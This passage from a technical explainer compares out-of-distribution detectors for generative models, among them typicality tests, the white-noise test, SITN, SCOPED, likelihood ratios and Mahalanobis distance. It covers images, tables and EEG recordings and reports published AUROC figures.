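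They then add a typicality penalty. Before decoding, they move the code along its own direction by $\lambda\,\xi(z)$, where

$$\xi(z) = -\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\lVert z\rVert - \sqrt d\,\big)\left(\frac{\lVert z\rVert - \sqrt d}{\sqrt d}\right)^2.$$

The further the code is from the sphere, the more it moves and the larger the reconstruction error. With $\lambda = 50$, the value used for CIFAR-10, a code one standard deviation from the sphere moves by about 0.008. Images altered by a stronger attack had a median code length of 63.9, and a code of that length moves by about 1.16.

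The table gives AUROCs for Glow.

| Trained on | OOD images | Distance from the sphere | Reconstruction error | Error with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | average of 11 sets | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| TinyImageNet | CelebA | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| TinyImageNet | bedrooms | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
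| TinyImageNet | Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| TinyImageNet | average of 10 sets | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Neither ingredient is reliable alone, but they fail on different images. The method also achieved AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.98 on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, which are larger than the images used in most studies of likelihood. It requires one extra pass through the flow in the reverse direction.

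Osada and colleagues left SVHN out of this comparison, so the results don't cover the pair of datasets that made the problem famous. The signal comes from rounding errors, so a change in numerical precision could alter it. An attacker would evade both parts of the test by finding an image whose code is typical and decodes accurately.

### The white-noise test

Wang and colleagues look for structure in an image that a model fails to predict. They treat the image as a sequence of pixel values and subtract from each value the model's prediction based on the earlier values. If the predictions are right on average, the resulting residuals are uncorrelated for an in-distribution image. Dividing each residual by its usual standard deviation then gives a white noise sequence $T_1,\dots,T_d$. The residuals of an unfamiliar image still contain some structure. For example, under a PixelCNN++ model trained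 on CIFAR-10, the outlines of faces are visible in the residuals of CelebA images.

The test measures this with the Box–Pierce statistic from the analysis of time series:

$$Q = d\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat\rho_l^2.$$

Here $\hat\rho_l$ is the average product of two residuals $l$ steps apart, which estimates their correlation. If the residuals are independent Gaussian noise, $Q$ averages about $L$, with a standard deviation of 4.5 when $L = 10$. A correlation of 0.1 at a single lag adds about 31 to $Q$ when $d = 3{,}072$. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, Wang and colleagues use only lags that are multiples of 96, which compare each pixel with those directly below it, because the other lags mostly add noise.

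They constructed an example that typicality can't detect. The first two residuals are a random point on a circle of radius $\sqrt2$, and every later pair repeats them. The average squared residual is then exactly 1, so the sequence lies on the typical sphere. But residuals two steps apart are identical, so the correlation at lag 2 is 1 and $Q$ is at least about $d$.

The white-noise test misses some images that a typicality test detects. If an image matches every prediction perfectly, its residuals are all zero, so $Q$ is also zero, which is the least suspicious value. The mean image under a Gaussian model is one example.

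The test needs accurate average predictions but not an accurate density, so even a linear model can supply the residuals. The table compares single-image AUROCs for the white-noise test and for a two-sided likelihood test that measures distance from the median.

| Trained on | OOD images | Deep model, two-sided likelihood | Deep model, white noise | Linear model, two-sided likelihood | Linear model, white noise |
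|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The linear version beats the deep one on five of the six pairs, and it requires no neural network. Wang and colleagues recommend it as a first check that takes little computation, but they also read the result as a criticism of the benchmarks. A linear model does not capture what a picture shows, so texture alone must be enough to separate most of these datasets.

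They therefore built harder comparisons. In one, the OOD images were CIFAR-100 photographs from classes with no counterpart in CIFAR-10. The white-noise test scored 0.58 with the deep autoregressive model and 0.60 with the linear one. It reached 0.84 when they applied the linear model to what a VAE had failed to reconstruct. Another comparison used synthetic images with similar backgrounds and textures but different subjects, and there the white-noise test no longer consistently outperformed plain likelihood.

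### Goodness of fit in noise space

The sphere test examines only the length of a code, and the white-noise test examines only its correlations. Signal in the Noise (SITN), a method by Bomatter and colleagues, checks the code more fully. It uses a flow-matching model to map an image back to a noise vector $z$ with $D$ elements. If the image is in-distribution and the model is accurate, these elements should look like $D$ independent draws from a one-dimensional standard Gaussian. With $D = 3{,}072$, a single image provides a sample large enough for ordinary goodness-of-fit tests.

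The first statistic checks whether the values have the right distribution. The Anderson–Darling statistic sorts them as $z_{(1)} \le \dots \le z_{(D)}$ and compares them with the Gaussian cumulative distribution function $\Phi$:

$$S_{\mathrm{AD}} = -D - \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi(z_{(i)}) + \ln\big(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big].$$

This statistic detects errors in the mean, spread or shape of the distribution. For true Gaussian draws, it exceeds 3.9 only about 1% of the time. For a vector of 3,072 zeros, it is about 1,187. It also detects the Gaussian with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8, whose inputs had exactly the right average likelihood.

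The second statistic is used to check for correlation. It is the standard deviation of the power spectrum of $z$ (the strength of each frequency) divided by the spectrum's mean. This ratio is about 1 for white noise and higher for a repeating pattern, because the pattern concentrates power in a few frequencies. Unlike the Box–Pierce statistic, it doesn't require choosing a maximum lag.

SITN converts each of its two statistics to a rank among held-out values, scaled from 0 to 1, and uses the larger rank as the image's score. A high rank on either statistic is therefore enough to make an image suspicious, whereas with Fisher's method an ordinary result on one statistic can weaken the evidence from the other. Using the larger rank also produces more false alarms. With a cut-off of 0.99, up to 2% of ordinary images would be flagged, so the operator has to calibrate the maximum itself to keep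 the rate at 1%.

Both statistics take far less computation than running the flow backwards. Neither needs the likelihood, which for this kind of model requires integrating an extra term along the whole path from image to noise.

Bomatter and colleagues report that SITN consistently outperformed plain likelihood, typicality and DoSE in tests across datasets with flow-matching models. They also find that, unlike likelihood-based methods, it is not biased by how simple or complex an image is.

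Their theoretical argument is weaker than it may appear. A perfect flow maps an OOD source as a whole to a distribution other than the Gaussian, but this doesn't mean that each image has an unusual code. If the flow mapped a source's images only to noise vectors whose first element is positive, every image would pass both tests. An imperfect flow maps even ordinary images to codes that are not quite Gaussian. Calibration on held-out images keeps the false alarm rate correct, but small deviations become harder to notice.

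### Slope and curvature in diffusion models

A diffusion model can provide a likelihood, but computing it may take 1,000 runs of the network for one image. The network directly gives the score with respect to the input, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, which points towards higher density. *SCOPED* builds a typicality test from this gradient and the curvature of the log-density.

The test rests on an identity that links the two. For each coordinate,

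$$\frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial x_i^2} = \frac{1}{p}\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x_i^2} - \left(\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x_i}\right)^2.$$

Averaging over samples from $p$ turns the first term on the right into the integral of $\partial^2 p/\partial x_i^2$, which is zero if the density flattens out far from the data. Summing over coordinates gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_x\log p(x)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(x)], \qquad \kappa(x) = -\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

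The squared gradient and the curvature $\kappa$ thus have the same average. The statistic is their ratio at a single input, $T(x) = \lVert\nabla_x\log p(x)\rVert^2/\kappa(x)$. Equal averages don't guarantee that this ratio is near 1 for each ordinary input.

For a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions, the gradient is $-x/\sigma^2$ and the curvature is $d/\sigma^2$, so

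$$T(x) = \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{d\sigma^2}.$$

In 3,072 dimensions, this statistic is close to 1 for nearly every sample, with a standard deviation of about 0.026, and is zero at the distribution's mean. For Gaussian data, however, it contains the same information as the likelihood, so a test that uses it misses exactly the same inputs as the likelihood-based typicality test.

The difference appears with less regular distributions, such as the earlier mixture of two Gaussians, where the typicality test gives its best scores to inputs that almost never occur. Near each cluster, the density is almost the same as that of a single Gaussian, so $T$ is close to 1 for inputs from either cluster. At a point between the clusters whose negative log-likelihood equals the entropy, $T$ is about 1.69, far outside the usual range. The ratio can adapt to each cluster because it depends only on the density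 nearby.

#### Running the test

Computing the curvature exactly would take one derivative per image dimension. *SCOPED* instead uses Hutchinson's estimator, which multiplies the matrix of derivatives by a random vector and recovers the sum of the diagonal on average. This takes about as much computation as one more run of the network. Since $T$ is not always near 1 in practice, *SCOPED* uses a kernel density estimate on in-distribution images to determine which values are rare. The standard version does this at two noise levels, one that preserves fine detail and one that keeps mainly coarse structure, and uses the result that more strongly suggests the input is out-of-distribution.

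The diffusion model in the image experiments was trained only on CelebA. When CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset, its images serve only to calibrate the test. The average in the table covers nine pairs of datasets.

| Method | Network runs per image | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CelebA against CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPED, two noise levels | 4 | 0.814 | 0.477 | 0.925 | 0.892 |
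| SCOPED, one noise level | 2 | 0.774 | 0.460 | 0.938 | 0.884 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.910 | 0.590 | 0.998 | 0.918 |
| Diffusion likelihood | 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.521 | 0.814 | 0.652 |
| Typicality with Glow | – | 0.870 | 0.548 | 0.634 | 0.832 |
| DoSE with Glow | – | 0.955 | 0.571 | 0.949 | 0.928 |

(DiffPath measures how the path from an image to noise changes direction and speed.)

SCOPED does much better than the diffusion model's own likelihood with a tiny fraction of the computation, but DoSE with an older Glow model still has the higher average. With the best noise level for each pair, SCOPED's average would rise to 0.944, including 0.768 on CIFAR-100, but an operator can't find those levels without OOD examples.

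Comparisons like this one also mix results from different ways of resizing images. Bomatter and colleagues point out that in DiffPath's experiments, its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when the lower-resolution images were enlarged, which blurred them, but 0.502 when the higher-resolution ones were shrunk instead. The SCOPED experiments first shrink all images to the lowest resolution in the comparison, so that any later enlargement blurs them equally.

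The test also works on data other than images. It perfectly separated recordings of a simulated humanoid robot trained to walk from recordings of one trained to stand, even though both obeyed the same physics.

### Typicality on pretrained representations

The same statistic works on the internal features of a large pretrained network. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) introduces ReSCOPED, which keeps the pretrained network fixed and trains a small diffusion model on its features for ordinary inputs. The diffusion model has about 8 million parameters and trains in two minutes on one graphics card. ReSCOPED adds about 5.4 milliseconds for a four-billion-parameter language model, so it can screen a request before the model starts to answer.

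They compare it with a much simpler detector, the Mahalanobis distance, which fits a single Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the features $z$ and flags inputs for which $(z-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$ is large. Neither method uses class labels. In the table, DINOv3 is a family of image networks, BERT is an older kind of language model, and Qwen3 is a newer kind. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, and its result is an average over two sets of OOD images chosen to resemble the images in it. CLINC150 contains requests to a digital assistant, and SST contains film reviews.

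| Pretrained network | In-distribution data | ReSCOPED | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | CIFAR-10, against CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| DINOv3, large | CIFAR-10, against CIFAR-100 | 0.969 | 0.970 |
| DINOv3, small | ImageNet-200 | 0.614 | 0.707 |
| DINOv3, base | ImageNet-200 | 0.834 | 0.797 |
| DINOv3, large | ImageNet-200 | 0.882 | 0.887 |
| BERT | CLINC150 | 0.815 | 0.791 |
| BERT | SST | 0.802 | 0.965 |
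| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | CLINC150 | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | SST | 0.949 | 0.951 |

With the large DINOv3 network, both detectors reach 0.97 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where DoSE, the Fisher combination and the standard version of SCOPED all stayed below 0.60. The comparison with Glow isn't equal, because DINOv3 learned from far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, but the choice of features clearly matters more here than the choice of statistic. The two detectors are practically equal with the largest networks. With weaker networks, either can score higher, and the Mahalanobis distance sometimes does so by a wide margin.

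A large Mahalanobis distance means a low density under the fitted Gaussian. Flagging large distances therefore applies Bishop's one-sided likelihood threshold to features instead of pixels, so it is also not a typicality test.

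## Choosing between the typicality test and other detectors

The choice of detector depends mainly on what the operator has besides ordinary data. With only a generative model, the operator can flag inputs with low likelihoods, flag inputs with unusually low or high likelihoods (the typicality test), or check other statistics from the same model. Examples of likely outliers, class labels or a large pretrained network make other detectors possible, but these also rely on assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs will appear.

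### A generative model alone

A short formula shows when a single-input typicality test is better than the older likelihood threshold. Suppose the log-likelihoods of in-distribution and OOD inputs are both Gaussian with the same standard deviation. If the threshold has an AUROC of $a$, the typicality statistic has an AUROC of

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

To see why, let $X$ and $Y$ be the negative log-likelihoods of a random in-distribution input and a random OOD input, each minus the in-distribution average. The OOD input looks less typical when $|Y| > |X|$, which happens when $Y-X$ and $Y+X$ have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, and each is positive with probability $a$.

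The result is higher than $a$ only when $a$ is below 0.5, so under these assumptions the typicality test helps only when the threshold does worse than guessing. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, $a$ is 0.06 and the formula gives 0.89, close to the 0.86 to 0.87 that Bergamin and colleagues measured. When the threshold works, looking in both directions lowers the AUROC. An AUROC of 0.99 falls only to 0.98, but 0.75 falls to 0.625. In large batches this loss hardly matters, because both rules detect nearly everything once the averages differ clearly.

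An operator without OOD examples can't measure $a$, but can often find out whether it might be above or below 0.5. The operator can blur some held-out images, add noise to others and take a few more with the lens covered, then check whether any of these plausible faults raises the likelihood. If one does, a one-sided threshold is unsafe.

This check is still necessary for newer models. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms that rectified flows, which are closely related to flow-matching models, still give simpler images higher likelihoods.

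### Likelihood ratios

If the operator knew the distribution $q$ of the outliers as well as the distribution $p$ of ordinary inputs, the best test would flag an input when

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} > \tau.$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test has a higher detection rate than the likelihood ratio test at the same false alarm rate. The false alarm rate limits how much in-distribution probability the flagged region can contain. Flagging the inputs with the highest ratios of outlier density to in-distribution density captures the most outlier probability within that limit.

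The ratio can detect outliers that the typicality test misses, as in the earlier Gaussian example of cancelling terms. There, the logarithm of the ratio averages −1,043 nats for ordinary inputs and 685 nats for the outliers, with standard deviations of about 56 and 30, so the ratio separates them essentially without error.

In practice nobody knows $q$, so every likelihood-ratio detector replaces it with a guess. Bishop's threshold is equivalent to guessing that outliers are equally likely to fall anywhere in the input space, which makes $q$ constant and the ratio highest where $p$ is lowest.

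#### A background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that likelihoods also fail on genomic sequences, because general background statistics mask the features specific to the training data. They train a second model on copies of the training data with some values randomly mutated, which is meant to destroy the distinctive features but keep the background statistics. Subtracting this model's log-likelihood from the main model's should then cancel the background and leave the distinctive part, so a low difference suggests that the input is out-of-distribution.

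The method assumes that outliers differ from ordinary inputs in the features that the mutations destroy, and that both models handle the background about equally well. If an outlier's background is also unusual, the subtraction may remove evidence that the input is an outlier.

Ren and colleagues report that the ratio significantly outperforms plain likelihood on images. Morningstar and colleagues got much worse results from the ratio when they compared it with single-input typicality on their own models. They used a mutation rate of 15%, the middle of the range that had worked for Ren and colleagues. The table gives the AUROCs.

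| Model | Trained on | OOD images | Plain likelihood | Typicality | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.503 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.064 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.914 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.520 |
| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.819 |

For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio and the plain likelihood agree to three decimals, so the background model must have left the ranking of the images almost unchanged. This looks more like a failure of the background model than a fair test of the idea. Morningstar and colleagues suspect that the method needs an autoregressive model, whose likelihood splits into one term per pixel, and that VAEs may not separate background from content in the same way. An operator who wants to use the ratio should therefore check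 that the background model changes the ranking.

#### A compression program

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) traced the high likelihoods to the simplicity of the images. They started from random noise, averaged neighbouring pixels over larger and larger areas, and enlarged the results to the original size. The smoother the image, the higher its likelihood. Across datasets, complexity accounted for most of the variance in likelihood. They suggest that a complexity estimate alone would detect outliers about as well as the likelihood does.

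Nobody can compute an image's complexity exactly, but the size of the file after lossless compression gives an upper bound. Serrà and colleagues subtract this size, $L(x)$, from the model's negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x;\theta)}{D} - L(x).$$

A high score $S$ suggests that an input is out of distribution. A compressor that needs $b$ bits for an image implicitly assigns it a probability of about $2^{-b}$, so $S$ is also the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, divided by the number of dimensions. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that the compressor also gives simple images a high probability, which offsets the high likelihood the model gives them.

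The next table applies the score to the CIFAR-10 Glow model described earlier. The compressed sizes are invented but plausible.

| Image | Model, bits per dimension | Compressor, bits per dimension | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3.5 | 6.0 | −2.5 |
| SVHN house number | 2.4 | 4.0 | −1.6 |
| Uniform grey | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Random noise | 15.8 | 8.0 | 7.8 |

All three kinds of outlier score higher than the photograph, although the model gives two of them higher likelihoods and one a lower likelihood. The score effectively compares how well the model and a general-purpose program compress an input, and it relies on the model's advantage being largest on familiar data. If the model has mainly learned how neighbouring pixels relate in any photograph, its advantage will be about as large on unfamiliar photographs, and the correction won't help.

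#### A model of images in general

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions and Features* (2020), Schirrmeister and colleagues replace the compressor with a second neural network. They train one flow on the ordinary data and another on 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection. An image is suspicious if its likelihood under the general model is too high relative to its likelihood under the specific one. This comparison largely cancels the effect of what both networks learn, such as how to predict a pixel from its neighbours.

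Their experiments with Glow suggest why this cancellation is useful. Glow encodes an image in stages, from fine detail to coarse structure. When they combined the early parts of one image's code with the final part of another's, the final part alone determined whether the result showed a house number or a CIFAR-10 object. Smoother fine detail raised the likelihood regardless of what the image showed.

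They also use images from the general collection in training, with a loss that treats the log-ratio as the output of a classifier between general and ordinary images. Both versions assume that outliers resemble the images in the collection. This suits a camera that might photograph the wrong object, but there is less reason to expect it to work for sensor faults or medical scans. The benchmark results are also hard to compare with those of the typicality test, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, so a general model trained on the full collection may have seen the supposed outliers.

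### Examples of likely outliers

With actual examples of outliers, the operator can estimate the ratio without modelling either density. If a classifier learns to distinguish equal numbers of ordinary inputs and outliers, Bayes' rule makes its odds equal to the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{in-distribution}\mid x)} = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this to find unknown objects in street scenes. They paste objects from other datasets into the training images and train a small classifier on the features that a fixed segmentation network computes for each pixel.

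Pasted objects are only a stand-in for whatever may appear on a real road. An ordinary classifier trained on them became overconfident in regions of feature space with little training data. Hölle and colleagues therefore have the network output an amount of evidence for each answer, $e_{\text{in}}$ and $e_{\text{out}}$, and set

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x) = \frac{e_{\text{out}}+1}{e_{\text{in}}+e_{\text{out}}+2}.$$

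With no evidence either way, the probability is one half and the ratio is 1. The detector had an average false positive rate of 2.5% across five driving benchmarks. Detectors score well on these benchmarks by finding distinct objects on or near a road, which pasted objects imitate fairly well.

Detectors trained with example outliers do worse when the examples don't represent the outliers that turn up later. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

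They also tested outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about a set of outliers. It improved detection for most sets of new classes but not for MNIST. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced versions of familiar images. For an operator who wants the system to keep working on slightly unusual inputs, the lost accuracy may outweigh the better detection.

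### Class labels

A classifier trained to label ordinary data can provide OOD scores with almost no extra computation. The most common score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any label. A low value suggests that the input is OOD. Other detectors use the features just before the classifier's final layer. The label-based form of the Mahalanobis distance measures how far these features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for their usual variation.

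Li and colleagues argue that neither score measures the right thing. The softmax probability reflects doubt about which label fits, and the distance reflects whether the features are unusual. A photograph can be ambiguous but familiar, or unfamiliar but clearly similar to one of the known classes.

Their measurements show large errors on images that people find easy to tell apart. They tested 14 networks trained or adapted for ImageNet on three sets of OOD images: objects from other classes, textures, and plants and animals. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, the maximum softmax probability missed 66.5% of the OOD images on average, and three related scores missed more than 60%. Better networks reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. On objects from other classes, the share missed fell from 77% for a standard ResNet-50 to 56% for a very large network pretrained on internet-scale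 data.

Both kinds of confusion appear in the data. Classifiers are uncertain about ImageNet photographs with several objects because these have more than one correct label. When Li and colleagues used these photographs alone as the ordinary data, the AUROC against new objects was only about 0.6. Striped textures caused the opposite error, with the networks as confident about them as about ordinary images, and detection was close to chance.

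Features can fail to separate OOD inputs from ordinary ones because training did not require the classifier to learn the relevant difference. After training on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a network gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both ordinary and OOD images to estimate the error that would remain whatever distance was used. Even with the largest pretrained network, this classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on new objects. They call the remaining error irreducible, although a non-linear classifier might reduce it.

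A larger part of the error came from features that were irrelevant to the particular outliers. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required the OOD images, and the directions that worked best for new objects made detection worse for textures and for plants and animals.

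In the same experiments, Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the features of ImageNet images, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with a much cruder one. The density's fit to ordinary images worsened, but detection of new objects steadily improved. A typicality test therefore won't necessarily do better than a classifier's score, even if it uses an accurate density.

Combining several weak scores does not reliably help. Adding the softmax probability to the Mahalanobis distance helped on textures for some networks, but gave no clear advantage on the other images.

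### Pretrained features

The DINOv3 results showed that large pretrained networks detect new classes that pixel likelihoods miss. A single Gaussian can be enough when the features are good, so if such a network is available, the Mahalanobis distance is worth trying before training a generative model.

A benchmark can exaggerate this advantage when the pretraining data includes the supposed outliers. Li and colleagues found a sudden improvement for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which their new objects came. An operator can reduce this risk by testing on images that are unlikely to be in the pretraining data, such as the organisation's own recordings.

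Performance also depends on the network that supplies the features. Kim and colleagues trained a simple flow on features from pretrained networks for ten image and text datasets and flagged inputs with low likelihood. The flow beat six other deep detectors on nine of the ten, but its AUROC ranged from 0.95 on CIFAR-10 features to 0.58 on SVHN features and 0.50 on film reviews. Features that describe objects well may contain little information about digits or the tone of a review.

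### Tables

On tabular data, a one-sided likelihood threshold is usually a better choice than the typicality test. Kim and colleagues trained flows on half of the normal rows in each of 47 datasets, tested them on the remaining rows and the anomalies, and compared the results with 13 other detectors.

| Measure | Likelihood threshold | Typicality test |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.858 | 0.818 |
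| Average rank among 14 detectors | 3.74 | 5.83 |
| Share of datasets ranked 9th or lower | 6% | 30% |

The typicality test performed about as well as the threshold on most datasets and noticeably worse on many of the rest. It was clearly better only on *yeast*, by about 8%. The formula predicts this pattern, since *yeast* was the only dataset on which the threshold did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.465. The comparison slightly favours the threshold, because the researchers chose the flow's settings to maximise the threshold's AUROC and then reused them for typicality. But even choosing the best settings for each dataset raised the threshold's average by only 0.012, so the choice of settings probably doesn't explain a gap of 0.04.

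The reversal is rare in tabular data partly because tables have fewer features than images. If features are independent, the difference in average log-likelihood between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs grows in proportion to the number of features $d$, while the standard deviation grows only with $\sqrt{d}$. Suppose each feature raises the log-likelihood of out-of-distribution inputs by 0.05 standard deviations. The total shift is then 0.22 standard deviations with 20 features and 2.8 with 3,072, which lowers a likelihood threshold's AUROC from 0.44 to 0.025.

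An experiment on images supports this. Kim and colleagues reduced CIFAR-100 and SVHN images to fewer, nearly independent components. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the likelihood threshold's AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. With SVHN as the training data, the AUROC against CIFAR-100 fell from 0.99 to 0.86. Using fewer components weakened the effect in both directions, but SVHN images still tended to get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-100 images when the model was trained on CIFAR-100.

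To compare how strongly features are correlated, Kim and colleagues estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension and divided it by the number of features. Stronger correlation gives a lower ratio. The ratio was at most 2% for four image datasets, but 39% to 81% for four of the tabular datasets. This comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the datasets also differ in subject and in the kinds of anomaly they contain. Kim and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to wide tables with strong correlations, such as genomic data. Since Ren and colleagues found that likelihoods fail on genomic sequences, a two-sided test is safer there.

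Real training tables often contain a few undetected anomalies. Raising their proportion from 1% to 5% lowered the threshold's AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04 in three datasets, so modest contamination does limited harm.

### Brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Bomatter and Gouk trained a flow-matching model and a classifier on two-second segments from TUAB, a hospital dataset with more than 2,300 participants. They then altered test recordings to imitate equipment or processing mistakes. The table gives single-input AUROCs for some of these changes. DoSE compares the likelihood's two components as well as the likelihood itself, and SITN checks whether an input's code looks like Gaussian noise.

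| Change | Softmax probability | Plain likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at 125 Hz instead of 100 | 0.517 | 0.369 | 0.559 | 0.556 | 0.947 |
| Sampling at 200 Hz | 0.383 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.549 | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.526 | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Different reference electrode | 0.517 | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
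| Frequencies below 8 Hz weakened | 0.446 | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
| Frequencies above 45 Hz weakened | 0.499 | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.505 | 0.822 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz weakened | 0.511 | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

As with images, changes that smooth the signal raise its likelihood, and completely flat segments have the highest likelihoods. The typicality test corrects the ranking when the change is severe, but it is somewhat less accurate than the plain likelihood when the likelihood already works. The test barely detects mild changes. The formula predicts 0.75 for sampling at 200 Hz, 0.97 for the strongest smoothing and 0.71 for shuffled channels, all close to the measured values.

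SITN is clearly the best detector in this table, but one of its inventors, Bomatter, also ran this comparison, so it would be useful for another group to replicate it. On a second dataset with 1,122 participants, DoSE did much better than it had on TUAB. It detected shuffled channels with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.968 for SITN and 0.819 for typicality, so how much the extra statistics help appears to depend on the data.

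The Mahalanobis distance on the classifier's features detected shuffled channels about as well as typicality did, with an AUROC of 0.775, but it usually ranked recordings without low frequencies as more ordinary than real ones, with an AUROC of 0.285.

#### Combining a detector with a classifier's confidence

The softmax probability was useless for detecting altered recordings, but it did predict which ordinary recordings the classifier would get wrong. Bomatter and Gouk therefore tried using it alongside the typicality test. The classifier had to tell normal from abnormal recordings, and they used a mixture of recordings in which the OOD half was sampled at 200 Hz.

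| Rule for rejecting inputs | Accuracy on ordinary data | Accuracy on the mixture | Share of the mixture accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Low softmax probability | 83.8% | 69.3% | 89.2% |
| SITN | 80.8% | 80.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 84.1% | 84.1% | 43.7% |

A typicality test could replace SITN in such a system, but with an AUROC of 0.816 it would miss far more of the altered recordings. No OOD detector substitutes for a measure of the classifier's uncertainty on ordinary but difficult cases.

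Generative detectors can work in small clinical studies. In a test with recordings sampled at 200 Hz, they beat classifier-based detectors even with five segments from each of 25 participants. Adding segments from new participants helped more than adding the same number from existing participants.

### Corrupted images

For corrupted photographs, combining a two-sided likelihood with another statistic gives the best results. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* tests models on 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10 and 15 of ImageNet200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, each at five severity levels. Its main detector, CovariateFlow, splits an image into a blurred version and the remaining fine detail, and models the detail given the blurred version.

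The paper uses "typicality" for the length of the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the input. Its score of 0.46 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is for that gradient length, so it doesn't contradict the 0.69 that Bomatter and colleagues found for the actual typicality test on the same corruptions.

The typicality statistic does appear in the paper as part of a combined score. With $\ell$ for an input's log-likelihood, $g$ for the length of its gradient, and means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ from the training data, the score is

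$$\left|\frac{\ell-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\right| + \left|\frac{g-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}\right|.$$

The term on the left is the single-input typicality statistic, measured in standard deviations. The table gives AUROCs averaged over all corruptions and severities.

| Model | Data | Plain likelihood | Gradient length | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | 0.577 | 0.416 | 0.693 |
| CovariateFlow | CIFAR-10 | 0.583 | 0.455 | 0.749 |
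| Glow | ImageNet200 | 0.362 | 0.510 | 0.645 |
| CovariateFlow | ImageNet200 | 0.255 | 0.618 | 0.723 |

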